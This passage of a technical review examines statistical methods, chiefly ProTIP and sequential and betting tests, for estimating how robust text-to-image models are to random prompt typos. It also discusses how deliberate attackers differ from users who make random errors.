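Richter and colleagues chose ε by measuring changes that they considered acceptable. For toxicity, one value was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 with its usual sampling settings and with different ones. With tolerances that low, the test in every run detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks. The detection rate fell as they raised ε towards a version's estimated distance from the original. For translation, they set ε to the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. After 100 samples, the test distinguished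 Llama 3 from a specialised multilingual model in nearly all of 32 runs.

An evaluator of image generators could set ε the same way, by measuring the effect of a rewording that users would accept. But the estimated distance depends on how well the network has learned. For two of the retrained models, the estimate was still rising when Richter and colleagues had used all their data, so an ε estimated from a small sample may not match the distance the test finds with a larger one.

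Richter and colleagues also compared their betting test with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every batch of 25 samples, up to 4,000. Both sets of answers came from the same model, so every detection was a false positive. The repeated test had false-positive rates of 8.3%, 0% and 8.3% on three models, and the betting test had rates of 4.2%, 0% and 0%. They conclude that repetition inflated the error on two of the three models, but with 24 runs per model, the repeated test produced four false positives in total and the betting test produced one.

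Four false positives in 72 runs is surprisingly few for a test repeated up to 160 times. A likely reason is that both sets of answers came from the same prompts. Some prompts draw more toxic answers than others, so this pairing lowers the false-positive rate of an ordinary two-sample test, as shared seeds do. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about repeated testing, although the mathematical argument against it is sound.

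### Better bets and paired comparisons

A betting test is faster when the evaluator stakes the right amount. Xu and colleagues apply betting to MMD, with a prediction function that improves as data accumulate. Earlier methods set the stake by how well past predictions did, including the poor early ones. Xu and colleagues instead set it by leaving out each past observation in turn, rebuilding the current prediction function from the rest, and checking how well it predicts the missing one. They also keep the stakes low while there is little evidence.

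On some problems, this raised the detection rate by more than five percentage points compared with two standard betting strategies. One experiment compared image features from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, with those from a later collection made to resemble it. This is similar to comparing two sets of generated images, but it does not show how many images would be needed to test a misspelt prompt.

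The usual anytime-valid tests detect a real effect less often than a fixed-size test with the same maximum number of observations. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with 100 observations and a true shift of 0.3 standard deviations. An ordinary z-test detects the shift 91% of the time. A standard sequential test detects it 79% of the time if it uses the true size of the shift, and 47% if it estimates that size as the data arrive.

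They show that the evaluator can avoid this loss of power by planning an ordinary test and, after each observation, computing the probability that it will end up significant if the null hypothesis holds for the remaining data. This probability starts at 5% and ends at 0 or 1, matching the ordinary test's result exactly. Tracking it is anytime-valid.

However, the evaluator rarely gets a definite result early. In Koning and van Meer's illustration, the probability passed 0.999 after 77 of the 100 observations, yet an extreme final value could still have reversed the result. They also discuss a 1982 rule that lets the evaluator stop once the probability passes a chosen level, such as 0.95, if the planned test is slightly stricter (4.75% instead of 5%). With 38 images planned from each prompt, stopping after 24 under this rule would require a z of about 3.4. ProTIP requires only 2.144 at that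 point, so it stops much earlier when the damage is moderate.

These tests could also compare wordings across many prompts instead of one. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tests whether two responses to the same input have the same distribution, given that input. The input could be a correctly spelt prompt, and the responses one image from that prompt and one from a misspelt version. The method uses the results for similar earlier prompts to predict what to expect from a new one. It allows the two responses to depend on each other, so the evaluator could generate both images from the same seed.

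Zheng and Zhang say their method could monitor diffusion models, among other systems, because it needs only samples and not the probability of each output. Of the experiments in this section, only those by Zhang and colleagues used text-to-image models.

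## From single verdicts to a robustness rate

Suppose the test finds that "A rde ball on green grass under a blue sky" is an adversarial example. The original prompt has ten words and 33 letters, and inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping one character can turn it into nearly 2,000 strings. Finding one adversarial example doesn't show how many of the others are harmful. If none are, hardly any user will run into the problem, but if half do as much damage as "rde", users will run into it often.

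Gao and colleagues' 84% attack success rate is the share of prompts for which a search found a harmful typing error, and it depends on how many candidates the search tried. It doesn't measure the share of ordinary typing errors that do harm, which Zhang and colleagues designed ProTIP to estimate.

### Defining the rate

Probabilistic robustness is the share of random perturbations that are not adversarial examples. For a prompt x, Zhang and colleagues define it as

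R = Σ I(x′) · Pr(x′)

where the sum runs over every perturbed prompt x′ that passes their text-similarity filter. Pr(x′) is the probability that the random procedure produces x′, and I(x′) is 1 if x′ is harmless and 0 if it is adversarial. If someone kept making random errors in the prompt, R is the fraction that would turn out harmless in the long run.

The robustness percentages in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* differ from a rate based on single verdicts because they depend on the average change in CLIP score. The same average could come from small changes on every prompt or large changes on a few.

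R depends on both the model and how the errors arise. In ProTIP, the evaluator chooses the share of words to alter, such as 10%, and the software picks one of five edits at random: inserting a letter ("daog"), substituting one ("rad" for "red"), swapping two ("garss"), deleting one ("bll") or hitting a neighbouring key ("whote"). Each type of edit gets a fifth of the probability, but the red-ball prompt allows only about 20 different swaps of neighbouring letters and nearly 1,100 insertions, so some strings are far more likely to be chosen than others.

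Zhang and colleagues also reject duplicates, which can distort the rate for a short prompt. Swaps and deletions should make up 40% of the sample, but the red-ball prompt has only about 50 of them, so they can make up at most an eighth of 400 distinct perturbations. If swaps do more harm than insertions, the sample will overstate the model's robustness. Keeping the duplicates and reusing their verdicts would avoid this and require no extra images.

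### Testing until the model passes

An evaluator who needs a decision sets a target b, such as 0.8, and a risk σ, such as 0.05. (In this section, σ is this risk and not the standard deviation of the scores.) ProTIP's target is

Pr(R ≥ b) ≥ 1 − σ

R is fixed but unknown, so the probability describes the procedure, not R. A model whose true rate is below b should pass at most 5% of the time.

The evaluation runs as follows:

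1. Generate a random perturbation of the prompt.
2. Run the sequential test on its images, and record 1 if the verdict is harmless or 0 if it is adversarial.
3. Compute h, the share of harmless verdicts so far, and subtract a margin ε.
4. If h − ε is at least b, stop and report a pass. If the budget has run out, report a fail along with the estimated rate. Otherwise, go back to the first step.

A fail means only that the evidence did not reach the target. The model's true rate may still be above b.

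The margin has to allow for chance and for the freedom to stop at any time. The standard tool for chance alone is Hoeffding's inequality. With n perturbations, it gives the margin

ε = √( ln(2/σ) / 2n )

This is valid only if the evaluator fixes n in advance. *PRoA* (2022), a method for testing image classifiers, points out that evaluators rarely know beforehand how many samples they will need. If they stop the first time the bound meets the target, it may have done so by chance, as can happen when someone stops an experiment as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05.

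Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, measured the problem by simulating 1,000 random walks, which are running totals of random steps that average zero. About 25% of them crossed the Hoeffding boundary within 100,000 steps, although at any single step chosen in advance the risk was no more than 5%. None of the walks crossed the wider boundary that the team had derived for flexible stopping. ProTIP uses this adaptive Hoeffding bound, which it took from *PRoA*:

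ε = √( [0.6 · log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + log(24/σ)/1.8] / n )

The term with a logarithm inside a logarithm widens the margin to allow for flexible stopping. This term grows so slowly that the margin still shrinks almost as fast as the ordinary one.

### Natural or base-10 logarithms

The formula doesn't give a base for "log", and the number of perturbations a model needs depends heavily on it. With natural logarithms and σ = 0.05, a model needs 146 perturbations to pass a target of 0.8, even if every one is harmless. Accepting more risk by raising σ lowers that minimum, but never below 103. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that a model reached the 0.8 target after 70 to 100 perturbations.

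Base-10 logarithms would allow a pass after 62 harmless perturbations, which fits the reported numbers. The paper's appendix also suggests base 10, because its derivatives of the margin contain the factor 1/ln 10. It gives one of them a value of 0.165, which would be 0.38 with natural logarithms. The README for Zhang and colleagues' code doesn't settle the question, because it lists settings but not the formula. It shows an example run with σ = 0.3, but even that would need at least 120 perturbations to pass with natural logarithms.

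Neither logarithm base explains one comparison in the paper. For one prompt, the ordinary Hoeffding bound gave a fail at 50 perturbations and ProTIP gave a pass at 78. Suppose the target was 0.8, σ was 0.05 and both bounds used base-10 logarithms. The fail would then require at least four adversarial verdicts among the first 50 perturbations, but the pass would allow at most one among the first 78. So either the two bounds used different bases, or the target or the sample of perturbations was different. Base 10 is the most likely explanation for ProTIP's early passes, but this is an inference.

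Zhao and colleagues state their theorem with natural logarithms, and their proof requires the coefficient in front of the double logarithm to exceed 0.55. ProTIP's coefficient of 0.6 meets this condition, but switching to base 10 has the same effect as lowering it to 0.26. They also prove that with a coefficient below 0.5, some random walks are certain to cross the boundary if they continue forever. If the experiments used base 10, the stated confidence of 1 − σ does not follow from the theorem.

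The practical danger is smaller than this suggests. Base-10 logarithms make the margin about a third too small, but the correct margin is much wider than necessary for rates near 0.8. By a rough calculation, a model with a true rate just below 0.8 would have well under a 1% chance of passing within 800 perturbations if the verdicts are correct and independent. Zhao and colleagues found that halving their boundary reduced accuracy below the required 95%, but mainly when the two outcomes were almost equally likely, which is when chance variation is greatest.

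### What flexible stopping costs

In the run with detailed results, 347 of 400 perturbations (0.8675) were harmless. For each of several bounds, the table shows its value for this result at 95% confidence and the number of perturbations needed to pass a target of 0.8 if all are harmless.

| Bound | Needed to pass 0.8 if all are harmless | Lower bound from 347 out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Hoeffding, natural logarithms | 146 | 0.75 |
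| Adaptive Hoeffding, base-10 logarithms | 62 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary Hoeffding, number fixed in advance | 47 | 0.80 |
| Exact binomial, number fixed in advance | 14 | 0.84 |

The exact binomial bound is the value of R at which 347 or more harmless verdicts out of 400 would occur 5% of the time. It uses the exact probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, ProTIP could not pass this model at 0.8 after 400 perturbations. If the share of harmless verdicts stayed at 0.8675, ProTIP would need about 1,320 perturbations to pass it.

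The gap between 0.84 and 0.75 looks like the price of flexible stopping, but a betting test of the kind described earlier shows that most of it is avoidable. Start with a wealth of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after each harmless verdict, and halve it after each adversarial one. If the true rate is 0.8, the average factor is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, and if the rate is lower, so is the factor. The evaluator can therefore stop and report a pass whenever the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of error. After 347 harmless and 53 adversarial verdicts, the wealth is

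1.125³⁴⁷ × 0.5⁵³ ≈ 62

This test would have passed the model, and the evaluator can check the result after every perturbation. If the true rate is 0.8675, the test needs about 290 perturbations on average. That takes about 7,250 images instead of 33,000, at the average of 25 images per perturbation estimated earlier for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The evaluator must choose the two factors before seeing any verdicts.

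Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more samples because it allows for the largest possible chance variation, which occurs at a rate of 0.5. The excess grows as the target rate approaches 1. To show that a model withstands 99.9% of random errors, an evaluator needs about 3,000 harmless perturbations in a row with the exact binomial bound, but about 6.5 million with the adaptive Hoeffding bound (using natural logarithms).

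ProTIP's formula uses 24 to account for errors in both directions, but a pass depends only on the lower bound. Using 12 instead lowers the minimum from 146 perturbations to 136, a smaller reduction that requires no new method.

### Results for three models

Zhang and colleagues took their prompts from MS-COCO captions. On their main example prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed the 0.8 target with 10% of the words altered but failed with 20% altered. Version 1.4 had a lower estimated rate than version 1.5 at 10%.

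They checked these estimates against a much larger experiment that approximated the true rate. They generated 1,000 perturbations, where ProTIP typically used 50 to 350, and kept generating images from each until the distribution of CLIP scores stopped changing. ProTIP's estimates moved towards this reference value as the number of perturbations grew, but stayed below it, as lower bounds should.

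The reference value is uncertain by about ±0.04 under the ordinary Hoeffding bound, and it relies on the same CLIP score as ProTIP. The comparison can therefore show that the shorter procedure approximates the longer one, but not that the perturbations with low scores are the ones people would call harmful.

Results for a single prompt are weak evidence about a model. The averages over 36 prompts, reported earlier for each look of the sequential test, give a range for the average share of harmless verdicts. The lower end counts every case still undecided at the last look as adversarial, and the upper end counts them all as harmless. As before, the calculation assumes 400 perturbations per prompt.

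| Model, 10% of words altered | Average share of harmless verdicts |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 to 0.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.66 to 0.72 |

All three models average below 0.8, and their ranges overlap too much for these averages to show which is the most robust.

Zhang and colleagues then used ProTIP to compare three programs that correct a prompt before it reaches the model: Autocorrect, Pyspellchecker and Gramformer. All three raised the estimated robustness on an example prompt. Autocorrect did best, both on that prompt and over 36 random prompts.

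This is a sensible use of a rate, because a defence against everyday typing errors should work on most of them, not just the worst one. But the ranking applies only to random character edits, which are close to the errors a spelling corrector is designed to fix. A corrector that looks only for words missing from its dictionary would leave "rad ball" alone, since "rad" is a word. A deliberate attacker could choose only edits that produce real words. Correctors can also damage a correct prompt, such as by changing an unusual name, and a test with only misspelt prompts won't reveal this.

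### How wrong verdicts change the rate

The bounds above treat every verdict as correct. In fact, the sequential test calls up to 5% of harmless perturbations adversarial, and it misses 30% of those that lower the average score by half a standard deviation. Suppose that every harmful perturbation does exactly this much damage. With many perturbations, the share of harmless verdicts then tends to

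h = 0.95R + 0.30(1 − R) = 0.30 + 0.65R

| True rate R | Share of harmless verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 |

The errors make fragile models look better and very robust models look worse. A model that every perturbation harms would still get a rate of 0.30. A perfectly robust one would get only about 0.95, so it could not reliably pass a target of 0.95 however long the evaluation ran.

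Testing more perturbations doesn't help, because the confidence bound then converges to h, not R. With enough perturbations, a model with a true rate of 0.78 would pass a target of 0.8. The wide Hoeffding margin is also a weakness, but at ProTIP's usual numbers it makes such a pass unlikely, which partly hides the effect of wrong verdicts. An evaluator who switches to a sharper bound also needs to correct for wrong verdicts.

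The correction reverses the formula:

R = (h − 0.30) / 0.65

To claim a true rate of 0.8, the evaluator would need a lower bound on h of 0.82. Dividing by 0.65 also increases the uncertainty by about half.

This only works if the two error rates are right, and the 30% applies to only one size of drop. The test misses far fewer of the perturbations that ruin every picture and far more of those that do slight damage. A better way is to retest a random sample of perturbations with several hundred images each and count how often the quick verdict was wrong in each direction. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 perturbations would have suited this, but the paper doesn't report error rates from it.

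Differences between defences shrink too. If one corrector truly raises R by 0.10 more than another, their observed rates will differ by only 0.065. The correctors should still rank in the same order, as long as the test makes errors equally often with each.

### When every verdict uses the same reference images

All the bounds also assume independent verdicts. This assumption fails if the evaluator compares every perturbation with the same reference images, because a reference set that happens to score high or low biases every verdict in the same direction.

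Suppose 80% of perturbations are harmless, the rest lower the average score by half a standard deviation, and the evaluator tests each perturbation once, comparing 38 of its images with the same 38 reference images. An average of 38 scores typically differs from the true average by about 0.16 standard deviations. If the reference average is too high by that amount, the test flags 9% of harmless perturbations as adversarial and misses 4% of harmful ones. If it is too low by the same amount, the test flags almost no harmless perturbations but misses 60% of harmful ones. The share of harmless verdicts approaches 0.73 in the first case and 0.92 in the second, for the same model and prompt.

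Errors at least this large would occur in about a third of evaluations. They would not be visible in the results, because the share of harmless verdicts would stabilize as usual and the margin would keep shrinking around the wrong value.

Neither Zhang and colleagues' paper nor the README says whether ProTIP generates new reference images for each perturbation. The surplus of early harmless verdicts noted above suggests that it reuses them. If so, the adaptive Hoeffding bound describes the uncertainty for only one set of reference images, and the true uncertainty about R is larger.

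Generating new reference images for every perturbation would solve the problem, but the large shared set described earlier solves most of it with less computation. With 400 reference images and 20 from each perturbation, the same kind of bad luck makes the share vary only between about 0.79 and 0.85. The evaluator can also repeat part of the evaluation with a second reference set and see how many verdicts change.

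### How the rate fits into robustness research

Most robustness research concerns the worst case. Zhao (2025), one of ProTIP's developers, lists three versions of this problem in the guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*: whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance of the input, how far away the nearest one is, and which one does the most damage. Probabilistic robustness instead concerns how likely a random perturbation is to be adversarial. Zhao argues that this is more practical for real applications, because worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary where nobody is attacking the model, especially if the model is large, and it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold.

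Nearly all of this work concerns image classifiers, for which each verdict takes a single run of the model. ProTIP is the only method for text-to-image models among the 15 entries in Zhao's table of estimators, but some of the others could be useful for image generation. One group uses multi-level splitting to estimate how often very rare failures occur, working towards them in stages instead of relying on random sampling to find them. Others measure the average damage from the worst perturbations, such as the worst 5%, which would distinguish a model that fails mildly from one that fails badly at the same rate.

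The guide also distinguishes the rate for one input from the average over all the inputs a system receives. To estimate the average for an image generator, an evaluator has to sample both prompts from real use and perturbations of those prompts. Because prompts differ so much, testing a few dozen perturbations on each of many prompts will usually be better than testing 400 on each of a few.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue that such methods, because they rely on approximations, can miss adversarial examples and so overstate a model's robustness. They also object that each method adds parameters that must be justified, until the result is a probability about a probability about a probability. They propose a measure based on exact hypothesis tests instead.

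The first objection applies to ProTIP's verdicts but not to its use of Hoeffding's inequality. Used correctly, the inequality understates robustness, as the comparison with the exact binomial bound shows. But damage that the verdicts miss makes fragile models look more robust than they are, and an exact test applied to the same verdicts would have the same fault. The complaint about parameters applies fully, because a pass depends on b, σ, the similarity threshold, the share of altered words, the mix of edits, and the error rates and number of images in the test for each perturbation.

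Random sampling with correct verdicts gives a valid bound on a robustness rate, though it can't guarantee that no adversarial example exists. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) are therefore too sweeping when they write, in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, that sampling-based approaches give no formal guarantees. Their own method certifies classifiers by sampling inputs and using an oracle, a procedure that reliably decides whether the classifier is robust around each input. Image generators have no such oracle, since even the verdict on a single misspelling is a statistical estimate.

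### Deliberate attackers

A robustness rate applies to users who make mistakes at random, but an attacker can try one misspelling after another and keep the first that works. If 347 out of 400 random errors are harmless, the chance of finding at least one harmful error is 51% after five tries and 96% after 22. Even a model that withstands 99% of random errors would have a 95% chance of failing within 299 tries. A rate that would satisfy most users therefore offers little protection against someone who can generate a few thousand images.

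Attackers can also search more cleverly and use edits outside the evaluator's random procedure. Random typing errors almost never produce strings chosen to move the text embedding, like those in the attack by Xia and colleagues, so such strings hardly affect R no matter how much damage they do. An evaluator concerned about sabotage has to search for the worst case.

For very small changes, the evaluator can check every possibility. Testing the roughly 2,000 single-character edits of the red-ball prompt would take about 50,000 images, at 25 per edit. Up to 100 edits could test as adversarial by chance even if all were harmless, so the evaluator would have to retest every apparent success with new seeds. With two edits there are nearly two million combinations, so only a search is practical. A search that finds no adversarial edits doesn't prove that there are none. As Mu and Lim note, the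 result depends on the attack, so a different attack could rank the same models differently.

Improving a model's worst case may also improve its average. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 image classifiers. In most cases, training on worst-case examples improved robustness to both deliberate attacks and random perturbations more than training aimed at random perturbations did, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures, which the other method did not. An evaluator could test whether the same is true of image generators by using the text encoders that Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained on the most damaging misspellings their software could find. Their published scores cover only deliberate attacks, so the evaluator would have to run the encoders on random typing errors and compare the rates.
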